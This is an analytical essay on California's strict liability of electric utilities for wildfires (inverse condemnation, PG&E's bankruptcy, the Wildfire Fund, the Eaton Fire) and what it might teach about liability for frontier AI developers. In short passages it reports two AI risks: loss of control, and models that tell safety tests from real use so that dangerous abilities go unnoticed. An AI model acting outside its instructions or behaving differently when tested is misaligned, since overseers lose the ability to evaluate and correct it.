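# Developer liability and precautionary capability shutoffs for frontier AI: lessons from utility-caused wildfires

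## Electric utilities, wildfires and frontier AI: the background

Electric power lines start some wildfires. In California, the company that owns the line must pay for the property such a fire destroys, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The state's large electric companies now switch lines off before dangerous weather to avoid starting fires. In October 2026, for example, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) warned of shutoffs that could affect more than two dozen counties and last for days (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E warns of more shutoffs as fire conditions continue threatening California grid*).

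Some people who work on AI policy have taken an interest in this record because the makers of the most capable AI models face similar questions. One is who should pay if a model contributes to a disaster, and whether the victims must first show that the developer was careless. Another is when to restrict a model that is already in use but has not yet done any harm. California has not settled the liability question for utilities. The legislature ended its 2026 session without shielding them from wildfire liability, and the share prices of PG&E and of Edison International, the parent of Southern California Edison, fell by 20% and 23%, according to *Wildfire costs loom over California legislative session* (DiGangi, 2026).

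### How power lines start fires

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the state's private utilities. According to the CPUC's *Senate Bill 254 Information and Recommendations* (2026), a line can start a fire in several ways:

- A device on the line breaks and throws a spark or an electric arc (a current jumping through the air).
- A wire falls, stays live and ignites the vegetation around it. Wind, a falling tree or poor maintenance can bring it down.
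- A branch, an animal or a vehicle touches a wire that is still in place.
- Two wires swing into each other. Engineers call this "conductor slap", and it can eject metal particles hot enough to light the grass below.

Some of these faults develop slowly. Texas A&M's *How Do Powerlines Cause Wildfires?* describes a branch that touched a line on and off for 24 hours and eventually burned the line down. Lines have protective devices that cut the current during a fault, but the arc may light a fire before they act. This is the basic reason for switching a line off before a fault occurs.

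On most days a spark from a power line does little damage, because most California wildfires are small and crews put them out quickly. The danger comes when dry vegetation and strong wind coincide. Hot summers dry out the vegetation, and California's strong offshore winds arrive in the fall. The CPUC's *Wildfire and Wildfire Safety* explains that a longer dry season makes this overlap more likely. The wind knocks down lines and throws branches into them, then drives the resulting fire faster than crews can contain it. *Wildfires and powerline ignitions* (Gershunov, 2025) associates the state's most destructive fires with dry, gusty downslope winds and says that power lines often ignite them.

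The statistics fit this account, although the number of very large fires is small. The CPUC counts power lines as the cause of about 9% of California's wildfires from 2011 to 2020, but 4 of the 11 most destructive ones. On the all-time list of the 20 most destructive fires, the state fire agency attributes 5 to power lines. Those 5 exclude the Eaton Fire of January 2025, whose cause investigators had not yet determined when the CPUC wrote. (The CPUC's website puts the share at "roughly half", which this count does not support.) PG&E, SDG&E and SCE (2025) submitted their own figures to the administrator of a state fund for wildfire claims, attributing 8% of ignitions and 24% of damages to utility equipment. These figures cover 2018 to 2024 and only the land where the state is responsible for firefighting. So power lines' share of the worst outcomes is three or four times their share of fires,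 even in figures from the utilities and the CPUC, which both want the utilities' liability reduced and so have some reason to prefer low numbers.

### The utilities, their regulators and how they earn money

Three private companies deliver most of California's electricity: PG&E, Southern California Edison (SCE) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E). PG&E's territory is about the size of North Dakota, and SCE's is about the size of Mississippi. Nearly a third of the three companies' overhead lines run through areas the CPUC classes as high fire-threat districts. The table shows the line mileage the utilities report and the profit rates the CPUC (2025) has authorized.

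| Utility | Miles of overhead line | Miles in high fire-threat districts | Authorized return on equity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 97,618 | 29,947 (31%) | 9.98% |
| SCE | 50,553 | 13,759 (27%) | 10.03% |
| SDG&E | 8,208 | 4,378 (53%) | 9.93% |

Each company has a near-monopoly in its territory. A grid is expensive to build and maintain no matter how much electricity it carries, and a second set of wires on the same street would mostly duplicate that expense. The state therefore keeps competitors out and, in exchange, controls prices. Local governments can buy electricity for their residents, but the utility still runs the wires, which are the part of the system that starts fires.

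Every four years the CPUC decides how much money each utility may collect from its customers, in a proceeding called a general rate case. Petek (2025), in *Assessing California's Climate Policies*, describes the method. Leaving out some smaller items, it comes to this:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (value of capital investments × rate of return)

Operating costs include maintenance, tree trimming and purchased power. Customers pay these back dollar for dollar, with no profit added. The utility's profit comes from the last term, the return on what it has invested in poles, wires and substations. If PG&E spends $1 million on new equipment, shareholders put up 52% of the money under the CPUC's current decision and may earn 9.98% a year on that part, or roughly $52,000 in the first year. Shareholders earn nothing on $1 million spent on tree trimming.

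The return is only a target, so a utility that runs over budget may earn less. And because the CPUC sets rates in advance from forecasts, a utility that spends less on maintenance than it forecast can keep the difference. A profit-seeking utility thus has reason to favor construction over upkeep, and to spend less on upkeep than its rates allow for. The legislature has weakened the incentive to favor construction for wildfire spending. According to the California Senate's *Annual Update to the Legislature* (2026), a 2019 law barred the utilities from earning a return on $5 billion of wildfire spending, and a 2025 law added $6 billion to that.

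The CPUC, which dates from 1911, shares oversight of wildfire safety with the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, which legislation passed in 2019 set up to work almost entirely on utility-caused fires. The office approves or rejects the wildfire mitigation plan that each utility must submit. It also grants the safety certification, a yearly approval that makes it easier for a utility to keep money it draws from the Wildfire Fund, the state's fund for paying claims from utility-caused fires. The office cannot impose fines, but it can recommend that the CPUC penalize a utility that fails to carry out its plan. The CPUC alone decides how much of the plan's cost customers will bear.

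### Frontier AI developers and the harms at issue

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering scientific questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The debate over developers' liability is mostly about very large-scale harms, and three kinds come up repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, discusses all three.

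The first is cyberattacks. According to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and groups with ties to governments already use AI tools in their operations. The second, biological misuse, is more speculative. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The tests did not show that anyone had used a model for this purpose. The third is that an AI system might act outside its instructions in ways its operators cannot easily stop, which Bengio and colleagues discuss as "loss of control".

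In cyberattacks and biological misuse, a criminal uses the company's model to harm the victim. Fires that start when a utility's wire falls usually involve no such third party, which makes it harder to apply a liability rule from one field to the other.

### Negligence, strict liability and liability caps

Under negligence, a company pays only for harm that results from its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. For example, a healthy tree that no inspector would have flagged might fall across a well-maintained power line and start a fire that burns down a house. The homeowner or the homeowner's insurer would bear the loss under a negligence rule, while the utility would bear it under strict liability.

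California holds utilities strictly liable for property damage from fires they cause, under a doctrine called inverse condemnation. A negligent utility can also owe uncapped damages for harms such as pain and suffering.

A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages a company must pay for one event or period. Lawmakers can combine a cap with either rule and can apply it to only some kinds of damages. Kansas, for instance, limits punitive damages (those added to the victim's compensation to punish the company) to $5 million.

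### A case study that compares utilities with AI companies

The most direct comparison of the two industries is *Case study: Safety standards on California utilities to prevent wildfires* (Joseph, 2023). Coby Joseph published it on October 26, 2023, on a standalone website and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often debate risks from AI. He was responding to a call from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for case studies that could inform safety standards for AI companies.

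The study took about 65 hours of research, interviews and writing. Joseph interviewed four people: Michael Wara, a Stanford scholar who advises the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety; Melissa Semcer, a former deputy director of that office; Tom Long of TURN, a group that takes part in CPUC proceedings; and Marc Joseph, a lawyer and the author's father. The group is small, and half of its members had worked for or with one of the regulators under discussion. Joseph often attributes a point to "one expert" without saying which, so it is hard to tell how widely people in the field share it. The study is better read as a careful survey by an outsider than as a test of any hypothesis.

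Joseph lists eight features of the utility case that may also hold for AI:

- A few companies pose the risk. Three utilities cover most of California.
- Nobody can eliminate the risk entirely, at least in the short to medium term.
- The risk has grown quickly, in the case of fire over about two decades.
- During that time, people were very unsure how large the risk was and where it came from.
- They were also unsure what safety measures would cost and how well they would work.
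- The safety rules partly resemble a licensing scheme, in which the regulator makes a fairly subjective judgment across many measures.
- Safety can cost the general public something, in this case through higher electricity rates.
- Reputation matters to the companies, since the public knows them well and the press and politicians discuss the danger widely.

He adds that some of these similarities may become dissimilarities as AI develops, and that the small number of companies is an uncertain one. That caution seems right, since Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework for managing frontier AI risks in 2025, already four times the number of large California utilities. They also describe most such efforts as voluntary, so the comparison to a licensing scheme applies more to rules governments might adopt than to rules most AI companies face now. The points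 about uncertainty seem the strongest, because much of the rest would also hold for chemical plants or dams. The list gives a reason to look at the utility record, including Joseph's finding that companies and regulators mostly acted only after disasters, but it cannot show that AI developers would respond to liability as utilities did.

### Where utilities and AI developers differ

The most obvious difference between electric utilities and AI developers is competition. A household in PG&E's territory cannot get power over another company's wires, and PG&E must by law serve anyone there who asks. An AI developer can turn customers away, and if it blocks some class of requests, users can often try another company's model within minutes. The restriction therefore hurts users less than a blackout would, but it also protects the public less, because someone planning an attack can switch too.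 Unlike a utility, the developer loses business to competitors.

Utilities and AI developers also set prices differently. A utility can ask the CPUC for cost recovery, which is permission to pass a cost on to customers through electricity rates. From 2019 to 2024, the three utilities received permission to recover about $40 billion in wildfire costs, according to the CPUC. An AI developer can raise its prices without permission, but its customers can leave. Its shareholders would therefore probably bear more of a large damages bill than a utility's would, unless its competitors faced similar costs and raised their prices too.

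A power line stays where the utility built it, and the utility can cut its current, but an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. As long as the developer keeps the file on its own servers, it can restrict what the model does or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the file or someone steals it, other people can run copies that the developer cannot switch off.

Finally, fire danger is much easier to measure than AI danger. Meteorologists forecast wind and humidity days ahead. The CPUC adopted a map in 2018 that sorts land into three tiers of fire threat, and it publishes utilities' reports, going back to 2014, of ignitions that spread more than a meter. AI has no agreed measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that safety tests before release have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.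 The difference is one of degree, though. According to Joseph, some experts argue that even the utilities' risk models focus too heavily on the median fire and too little on the catastrophic one.

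## Inverse condemnation: why California utilities pay without fault

A government can take someone's land for a road if it pays for the land. Lawyers call this condemnation, and the power to do it eminent domain. Sometimes a government damages property without taking it, for example when the soil under a new road slides into a house. The owner can then sue for the compensation the government should have paid, a claim called inverse condemnation. California courts also allow this claim against private electric companies. No other state clearly does, according to *Wildfire Liability in California*, a primer from the environmental law blog Legal Planet.

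### From a landslide to a bird on a pole

An inverse condemnation claim rests on Article I, section 19 of the California Constitution, which allows private property to be "taken or damaged for a public use" only if the owner receives just compensation. The U.S. Constitution mentions only taking. California added the words "or damaged" in 1879, and its courts then disagreed for decades about what those words covered. Some decisions let owners recover for damage from a public work even if the government had built it carefully. Others allowed a claim only if a private person would have been liable for the same act.

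The California Supreme Court settled most of this in *Albers v. County of Los Angeles* (1965). Los Angeles County was extending a boulevard through the Palos Verdes Hills, across a prehistoric landslide that experts believed had stopped moving. The county and its contractors placed some 175,000 cubic yards of earth on it. In 1956 the hillside began to slide toward the ocean, carrying many homes with it. The trial judge found that nobody had been negligent but awarded the owners $5.36 million.

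The California Supreme Court upheld the award. It held that the government must pay when a public work "as deliberately designed and constructed" physically injures real property, even if nobody could have foreseen the injury. It made two exceptions, for police powers and some kinds of drainage. The court confirmed in *Holtz v. Superior Court* (1970) that a government's liability need not match a private person's.

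Several of the court's reasons in *Albers* were about fairness. Taxpayers could absorb the cost with much less hardship than the owners could, and owners who received nothing would contribute more than their proper share to the road. The court added that liability for damage nobody can foresee is unlikely to discourage a county from building roads. By the same logic, such liability is unlikely to make the county build them more carefully. The rule therefore began mainly as a way to share losses, and any effect on safety was secondary.

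The courts extended the rule to a private electric company after a fire in October 1993. Strong winds snapped a Southern California Edison line in San Bernardino County, and it touched a higher-voltage line. The surge destroyed a protective device on a pole three-quarters of a mile away, and hot fragments of the device fell into the brush. A jury found Edison negligent and awarded Virgil and Alice Barham $400,500. The Barhams appealed because the trial court had rejected their inverse condemnation claim, which would have also entitled them to interest and legal costs.

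Fire victims won in the California Court of Appeal's *Barham v. Southern Cal. Edison Co.* (1999). City-owned utilities had already paid for nearly identical fires, and the court saw no rational basis for treating victims differently because a private company ran the wires. State law lets electric companies condemn land for their lines, and the circuit was a public use because it served more than 1,000 households. The court also relied on a 1979 employment discrimination case in which the California Supreme Court had compared a regulated telephone company to a government agency.

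Since the jury had found Edison negligent, *Barham* did not test whether a careful utility would have to pay. That question came up after a large bird got past Edison's animal guards in January 2006 and touched a live line and a grounded part at the same time. The resulting fault burned several of Pacific Bell's underground telephone cables, causing $74,767.39 of damage. Pacific Bell dropped its negligence claim before trial and won on inverse condemnation alone. With interest, attorney fees and costs, the judgment came to $123,841.95.

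In *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. Southern California Edison Co.* (2012), the California Court of Appeal rejected both of Edison's grounds for appeal. The first was that Edison was a private company. The court replied that, unlike private companies that had defeated inverse condemnation claims, Edison had a monopoly through an exclusive state franchise. Gradwohl (2020), a law review comment, also identifies this monopoly status as the basis for holding utilities strictly liable.

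Edison also asked for the reasonableness test that California courts use when a levee or other flood control project fails. The California Court of Appeal refused because a levee protects land that might flood anyway, whereas Edison's equipment created the danger to Pacific Bell's cables.

### What a plaintiff must prove and can recover

A property owner has to show that a public entity, or a company the courts treat as one, damaged the property for a public use. The public use is the power line, not the fire. Edison has argued unsuccessfully that a wildfire serves no public purpose.

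The owner must also prove causation, and on this point the law has become stricter. In the California Supreme Court's *City of Oroville v. Superior Court* (2019), tree roots had blocked a city sewer, and sewage came up through the sinks and toilets of a dental office. The dentists had no backwater valve, which was required by law and would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. The court ruled that the city did not have to pay. An owner must show that a risk inherent in the design, construction or maintenance of the public work was a substantial cause of the damage, not merely that the public work played some part.

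The California Supreme Court objected to treating inverse condemnation as strict liability, as a specialist blog reported in *Cal Supreme Court Stop Saying Inverse Condemnation Is Strict Liability* (2019). But a property owner still does not have to prove carelessness. The court gave the example of a city that sensibly decides to repair its pipes only when they break. The city has to pay for the resulting damage because the whole community benefits from the savings.

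Edison relied on *Oroville* in a case about the 2017 Thomas Fire. An avocado farm and other plaintiffs had accused it of neglecting its poles. Edison argued that a fire caused by neglect was avoidable, and so could not be an inherent risk of its system. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Simple Avo Paradise Ranch, LLC v. Southern California Edison Company* (2024). According to the complaint, Edison had changed its software so that the share of poles counted as needing repair fell from 22% to 9%, and the court considered this the kind of cost-saving choice that *Oroville* had described. The court decided only that the complaint stated a valid claim, not whether Edison was liable.

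The California Supreme Court has not yet ruled directly on whether utilities are liable for wildfires under inverse condemnation. In Legal Planet's *$75k and a Dead Bird*, Travis Ritchie suggests that the court could use *Oroville* to limit their liability, perhaps by treating a homeowner's failure to clear brush like the dentists' failure to install a valve.

Victims usually have reason to bring a negligence claim as well, because the two claims cover different losses. The table draws on the Legal Planet primer and Riddle (2018), *Inverse condemnation and damage to private property*. Riddle is a lawyer who represents fire victims.

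| | Inverse condemnation | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | No | Yes |
| Possible defendants | Public entities, and utilities that courts treat as public | Anyone |
| Losses covered | Damage to land, buildings and belongings | Also personal injury, lost profits and reforestation costs |
| Victim's legal and expert fees | The defendant pays reasonable fees | The victim usually pays |
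| Punitive damages | No | Not for carelessness alone |

A family that lost a relative in a fire therefore cannot recover for the death through inverse condemnation, even if a power line clearly started the fire.

### The loss-spreading argument

The main justification for liability without fault is that those who benefit from a public service should share the damage it does. Everyone in a utility's territory uses the wires, but a fire ruins only the households in its path. If the utility compensates those households and raises its rates to cover the expense, each customer pays a small part of the loss.

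Fires that SDG&E's equipment started near San Diego in 2007 destroyed more than 1,300 homes and killed two people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego utility customers won’t have to foot costs from 2007 wildfires* (2017). SDG&E later asked to charge its customers $379 million of what it had paid out, which would have cost a typical household $1.67 a month for six years, or about $120 in total.

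Inverse condemnation draws objections even when it spreads losses as intended. Legal Planet notes that people who expect compensation have less reason to avoid living in dangerous places. Cal Advocates, the state's advocate for electricity customers, complained about the burden on them in *Ratepayer Impacts of Strict Liability and Inverse Condemnation* (2023), and a 2026 state report recommended ending the doctrine for utilities.

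More basically, the argument works only if the utility can collect the money from its customers. A city can raise taxes, but a private utility needs the CPUC's permission to raise its rates. Edison pointed this out in *Pacific Bell*, and the California Court of Appeal answered that Edison had offered no evidence that the CPUC would refuse. The question probably did not seem urgent, because about $124,000 was at stake.

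### The CPUC refuses to pass on the cost of the 2007 fires

Five years later, the CPUC did refuse. SDG&E had spent $2.4 billion on claims and legal fees from three fires. Insurance covered $1.1 billion, and a cable company and three contractors paid $824 million. SDG&E assigned part of the rest to federally regulated rates, offered to absorb $42 million, and in 2015 asked the CPUC to let it recover the remaining $379 million from customers.

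California law permits only "just and reasonable" charges. To apply this rule, the CPUC asks whether the utility behaved as a prudent manager would have, given what it knew or should have known at the time. The utility has to prove that it did. In the CPUC's *Decision Denying Application* (2017), the commissioners concluded that SDG&E had failed to prove this for any of the fires:

- **Witch Fire.** A line faulted three times in three and a half hours, during an official warning of dangerous fire weather. In the previous 24 years, it had faulted more than once in a day only nine times. SDG&E did not switch the line off until six and a half hours after the first fault, when the fire had been burning for about three hours.
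- **Guejito Fire.** A cable company's wire was 3.3 feet from an SDG&E power line, although the rules required 6 feet. SDG&E's inspections had missed this.
- **Rice Fire.** A limb fell from a fast-growing sycamore that SDG&E had last trimmed in February 2005. In July 2007 an inspector had marked the tree for trimming within three months, but nobody had trimmed it by the time of the fire in October.

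SDG&E's shareholders therefore had to bear the $379 million. The utilities complained that the rules were incompatible, because how careful they had been mattered a great deal at the CPUC but not in court. They argued that the CPUC should have asked only whether SDG&E had settled the claims on reasonable terms.

The CPUC disagreed. In its *Order Denying Rehearing of Decision (D.) 17-11-033* (2018), it acknowledged that courts had assumed utilities could pass these costs on, but wrote that assumptions "are not legal requirements". It said it could not set aside the statute on reasonable charges, even if a court had found SDG&E strictly liable.

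The utilities' argument had some merit, but the 2007 fires were a poor case for making it. The CPUC found that the company had managed its lines badly, and said it would have approved the charges for a prudent one. The decision did expose a gap between the two rules. Victims can recover their losses without proving that the utility was careless, but to pass those losses on to customers, the utility must prove that it was careful, and following normal industry practice is not always enough. If the evidence is unclear, shareholders pay, so for them the combined system resembles negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

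### How the courts answered

SDG&E asked the California Court of Appeal to overturn the decision, but in *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018) the court declined to review it. The court observed that a prudent utility could have passed the costs on whether or not it was strictly liable, and that SDG&E had chosen to settle with the victims instead of continuing to argue that inverse condemnation did not apply to it.

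San Diego Gas & Electric's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019) then asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether a state violates the U.S. Constitution by making a private utility strictly liable without ensuring that customers share the cost. The Court declined to hear the case.

Edison raised the issue again over the Thomas Fire, this time with evidence that had been missing in *Pacific Bell*. The CPUC had refused to let another utility, SDG&E, recover its costs through rates. The California Court of Appeal rejected Edison's argument because the CPUC decides each application on its facts, so its refusal of SDG&E did not establish that it would refuse Edison. The court also said that *Pacific Bell* had never assumed that utilities could raise rates at will. It described the principle behind the doctrine as being that individual owners should not carry a disproportionate share of the risks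 of something that benefits everyone. The court did not decide whether Edison could recover the cost, or say what would follow if it could not.

This answer protects the victims but gives up part of the original argument. When customers cover the loss, the people who benefit from the power line pay for the damage it causes. When shareholders cover it, the loss is still spread over many people, but most of them may never have used SDG&E's electricity. The remaining argument is that a large company can bear a loss more easily than a family can, which would be equally true of a large company with no public role.

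### Would the reasoning reach an AI developer?

AI developers lack three of the features that made Edison resemble a government: the power to take land, a state-protected monopoly and regulated prices. They partly share two others, public use and the ability to spread losses.

Public use is the closest match. In *Barham*, the California Court of Appeal said that the main constitutional concern was the public use, not the type of organization responsible for it, and a circuit serving 1,000 households qualified. A popular AI model has far more users, but the number of users cannot be sufficient, or supermarkets would qualify too. Unlike a utility, an AI developer chooses its customers and serves them under private contracts. Private contracting also mattered in *Cantu v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co.* (1987), where PG&E avoided liability for a landslide partly because it had dug the trench in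 question under a contract with the builder of a 16-lot subdivision. The case for public use would be stronger if a model helped to run a city's water system, although the owner of a flooded house might then sue the city instead.

AI developers cannot condemn land, so they have to buy or lease sites for their data centers. According to the *Inverse Condemnation Fact Sheet* from the League of California Cities and CSAC, which represent the state's cities and counties, a utility that accepts the power to condemn must also accept liability without fault. AI developers do not have that power, so this argument gives no reason to impose the liability on them.

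AI developers' lack of a state-protected monopoly may be the most serious gap in the analogy to utilities, since the court in *Pacific Bell* used Edison's monopoly to distinguish it from other private companies. An AI developer that outcompeted every rival would still not fill this gap, because Edison's position came directly from a franchise that kept competitors out. A government license to train frontier models would be somewhat closer, but holding a license does not usually prevent others from getting one.

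Unlike SDG&E, an AI developer would have no regulator that could stop it from raising prices after a disaster, but competition might prevent it from doing so. The developer would do better to spread the loss in advance, through insurance or slightly higher prices.

With AI, the people who pay would also be different from the people at risk. Households near San Diego use SDG&E's electricity and live near its lines, and consumer groups objected that higher rates would fall on some of the fires' victims. But a cyberattack might shut down a hospital in a country where the AI developer has hardly any customers.

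Even if all five features were present, the doctrine would leave out much of the harm that people fear from AI. It covers damage to property, so it would provide no compensation for deaths in a biological attack, and probably little for a cyberattack that halted a business without physical damage.

Causation would be another obstacle. *Oroville* requires the damage to be close to an unavoidable consequence of the system as planned, and a court might not see a criminal's misuse of a model that way. A plaintiff company that had failed to install a security update would also resemble the dentists, who had not installed their valve. The doctrine fits better if an AI system damages property on its own.

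Part of the argument holds even without a monopoly or eminent domain. If an activity benefits many people and occasionally ruins a few, it is unfair for those few to bear the whole loss. This seems right, but it shows only that someone should compensate them. Taxpayers could do so, as they did in *Albers*.

A better reason for making the developer pay comes from *Oroville*, where the California Supreme Court reasoned that whoever plans a public work can judge its risks better than the neighbors can, and should pay if it saves money on a precaution and the risk then materializes. This applies to AI developers at least as well as to cities, because a developer usually knows more about its model's weaknesses than outsiders do. But who can best control a risk is also a standard argument for strict liability in ordinary tort law, so supporters of strict liability for AI developers can make it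 without inverse condemnation.

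## Wildfire claims, bankruptcy and the California Wildfire Fund

SDG&E's shareholders could afford the $379 million that the CPUC made them bear for the 2007 fires, but a decade later PG&E could not pay its wildfire costs. California responded by creating a fund to pay fire victims on the utilities' behalf, and a single fire in 2025 may use it up.

### PG&E files for bankruptcy

In October 2017, a group of fires burned through the wine country north of San Francisco. In November 2018, the Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise. It killed 85 people, destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, and remains the most destructive wildfire in California's history, according to ABC News' *Newsom returns to a defining California fight* (2026). Investigators found that PG&E's equipment had started the fire.

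PG&E estimated in January 2019 that its liability for the 2017 and 2018 wildfires could exceed $30 billion. Its market value had been about $25 billion the day before the Camp Fire. The company could not count on charging its customers to cover the difference, because the CPUC had rejected a similar request from SDG&E 14 months earlier.

PG&E filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on January 29, 2019. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while the court freezes lawsuits against it and its creditors negotiate over what they will receive. PG&E's customers therefore kept their electricity, but fire victims could no longer take their cases to trial in the ordinary way. Further cuts to the other two utilities' credit ratings might have put them in default on billions of dollars of debt, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California’s Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes*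 (2026).

PG&E eventually agreed to pay about $25.5 billion for the fires. Insurers, which had already paid many homeowners and wanted reimbursement, received $11 billion. Local governments received $1 billion, and individual victims were to receive $13.5 billion. The victims got half of their money in PG&E stock, while the insurers and governments were paid entirely in cash, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

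The victims also had to decide quickly, because the legislature had made PG&E's access to the new state fund conditional on resolving the bankruptcy by June 30, 2020. The victims voted on the $13.5 billion before anyone had worked out how much they had lost.

### What the victims received

The Fire Victim Trust took over the cash and the stock in July 2020. It decided what each claim was worth and paid every victim the same percentage of that amount. The percentage rose as the trust sold its stock and learned how much the claims would total.

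| Date | Share of each approved award paid so far |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30% |
| February 2022 | 45% |
| April 2024 | 66% |
| October 2024 | 70% |
| October 2026 (final) | 71.25% |

The trust paid slowly, especially at first. By the end of June 2021 it had paid only $436.4 million, or 3.2% of the $13.5 billion, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*. The last payment came almost eight years after the Camp Fire. The trust also covers a 2015 fire, whose victims waited 11 years.

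By the end of October 2026, the Fire Victim Trust had paid $13.96 billion on awards of $19.57 billion, to about 66,000 people. A family with an approved award of $500,000 would have received $356,250 in total. Lawyers' fees usually come out of such payments, and the California Earthquake Authority estimates that legal costs reduce what survivors of utility fires keep by 25% to 40%. That would leave this family with between $214,000 and $267,000.

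The trust sold its last 67.7 million shares in December 2023, which brought its total to more than $14 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments*. That exceeded the promised $13.5 billion, so the stock does not explain the shortfall. The shares needed to reach about $14 for the trust to collect the promised amount, and in 2021, before the price recovered, they were trading at around $10. At that price, with roughly 478 million shares, the trust would have been about $1.9 billion short.

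The stock therefore delayed the payments more than it reduced them. Even if PG&E had paid the full $13.5 billion in cash on the first day, the money would have covered only 69% of the awards. Victims were underpaid mainly because the settlement fixed the total in advance and set it too low. "In bankruptcy, no one gets 100%," Cathy Yanni, who runs the trust, told victims who had expected full payment.

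The stock, however, meant that for more than three years the victims' compensation depended on the share price of the company whose fires had destroyed their homes. Another large PG&E fire could have reduced that compensation.

### How the Wildfire Fund works

In July 2019, with PG&E in bankruptcy, the legislature passed AB 1054, which created the Wildfire Fund. The fund can pay about $21 billion in claims from fires that the three large utilities start. It was meant to last 10 to 15 years, by which time safety spending was supposed to have made such fires rarer and smaller.

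Shareholders of the three companies contribute half of the money, $10.5 billion, and cannot recover it through rates. Customers contribute the other half through a surcharge of about $2.50 a month that runs until the end of 2035. Losses are now spread more widely, so a household in San Diego helps pay for a fire that PG&E starts 500 miles away. The California Earthquake Authority, a state-created insurer that administers the fund, says the losses are shared among about 11 million of California's 13.8 million households.

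A utility can draw on the fund when claims from its fires in one year exceed $1 billion or the insurance it has to carry, whichever is greater. The fund pays before the CPUC decides whether the utility acted reasonably. This order matters because PG&E's immediate problem in 2019 was that it might owe a huge sum within a few years and could not borrow it.

The CPUC then reviews the utility's conduct to decide whether it must repay the fund. AB 1054 changed the rules for this review in the utilities' favor. After the 2007 fires, SDG&E had to prove that it had been prudent. Now the CPUC presumes that a utility acted reasonably if it had a valid safety certification when the fire started. If another party, such as a consumer group, raises "serious doubt" about this, the utility must prove that it acted reasonably. The CPUC can also split the cost, taking into account wind, humidity and other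 factors the utility did not control.

To get the certification, a utility needs an approved wildfire mitigation plan, a board committee that oversees safety, and executive pay that depends partly on safety, among other things. These requirements concern the company as a whole, so a utility can meet all of them and still have a badly maintained line.

The presumption would probably not have helped SDG&E in 2007, because the repeated faults on the Witch Fire line seem like enough to raise serious doubt. It should help more when the evidence is thin or has burned. It is hard to say how much more, because the new rules have rarely been used. PG&E did not ask the CPUC to review its costs from the 2019 Kincade Fire and the 2021 Dixie Fire until 2025.

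A utility that fails the review must repay the fund, but AB 1054 caps repayment over any three-year period at 20% of the equity its shareholders have invested in its transmission and distribution system. For Southern California Edison, that is about $4 billion. The cap does not apply if the utility had no valid certification or acted with conscious or willful disregard for other people's safety.

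### An example fire

Suppose an Edison line starts a fire that leads to $6 billion in valid claims, and Edison has had no other large fires recently. Edison pays the first $1 billion, mostly from insurance that its customers pay for. The Wildfire Fund pays the other $5 billion, so victims do not have to wait for the CPUC.

Edison then applies to the CPUC for review. The table shows what happens next for this fire and for one with $20 billion in claims, assuming for simplicity that the fund has enough money.

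| The CPUC's finding | Edison repays after the $6 billion fire | Edison repays after the $20 billion fire |
|---|---|---|
| Edison acted reasonably | $0 | $0 |
| 40% of the cost was due to unreasonable conduct | $2 billion | $4 billion (capped) |
| All of it was due to unreasonable conduct | $4 billion (capped) | $4 billion (capped) |
| All of it was, and Edison had no certification | $5 billion | $19 billion |

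If Edison had already repaid the fund $1.5 billion for another fire in the same three years, its remaining cap would be $2.5 billion.

In the $20 billion fire, the certification saves a careless Edison $15 billion, which gives the company a very strong reason to keep it. But the cap also means Edison's shareholders pay nothing toward damage beyond about $5 billion. Investors like the cap because it makes the worst case survivable. Its drawback is that it weakens the company's financial reason to prevent the largest fires, which are the ones the public most wants prevented.

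### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire started on January 7, 2025, in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles, during a severe windstorm. It killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. In August 2026, the county fire department concluded that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Edison tower had caused the fire, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026). The line had been idle since 1971. Lawyers for the victims say a power surge on a nearby active line created a magnetic field that briefly put current back into the idle line.

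Early estimates of insured losses alone exceeded $15 billion, and the California Earthquake Authority warned that the fire "may well deplete" the fund. The $21 billion includes customer surcharges that the fund will not collect for years, and the fund also has to cover claims from the Kincade and Dixie fires.

Edison and its parent company face around 2,000 lawsuits from 38,000 plaintiffs, according to *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'* (DiGangi, 2026). The first trial, set for late January 2027, will cover inverse condemnation. Edison argued that the doctrine should not apply because a line unused for more than 50 years no longer served the public. In October 2026, Judge Laura Seigle declined to dismiss the claim on this basis, noting that Edison had cited no legal authority for its argument. She had also refused to decide the issue in the insurers' favor without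 a trial.

Edison held a safety certification when the fire started, so it should not have to repay the fund more than about $4 billion. The main way Edison could lose this cap is a finding of willful disregard, which is probably why its shares fell in October 2026 over allegations of willful misconduct.

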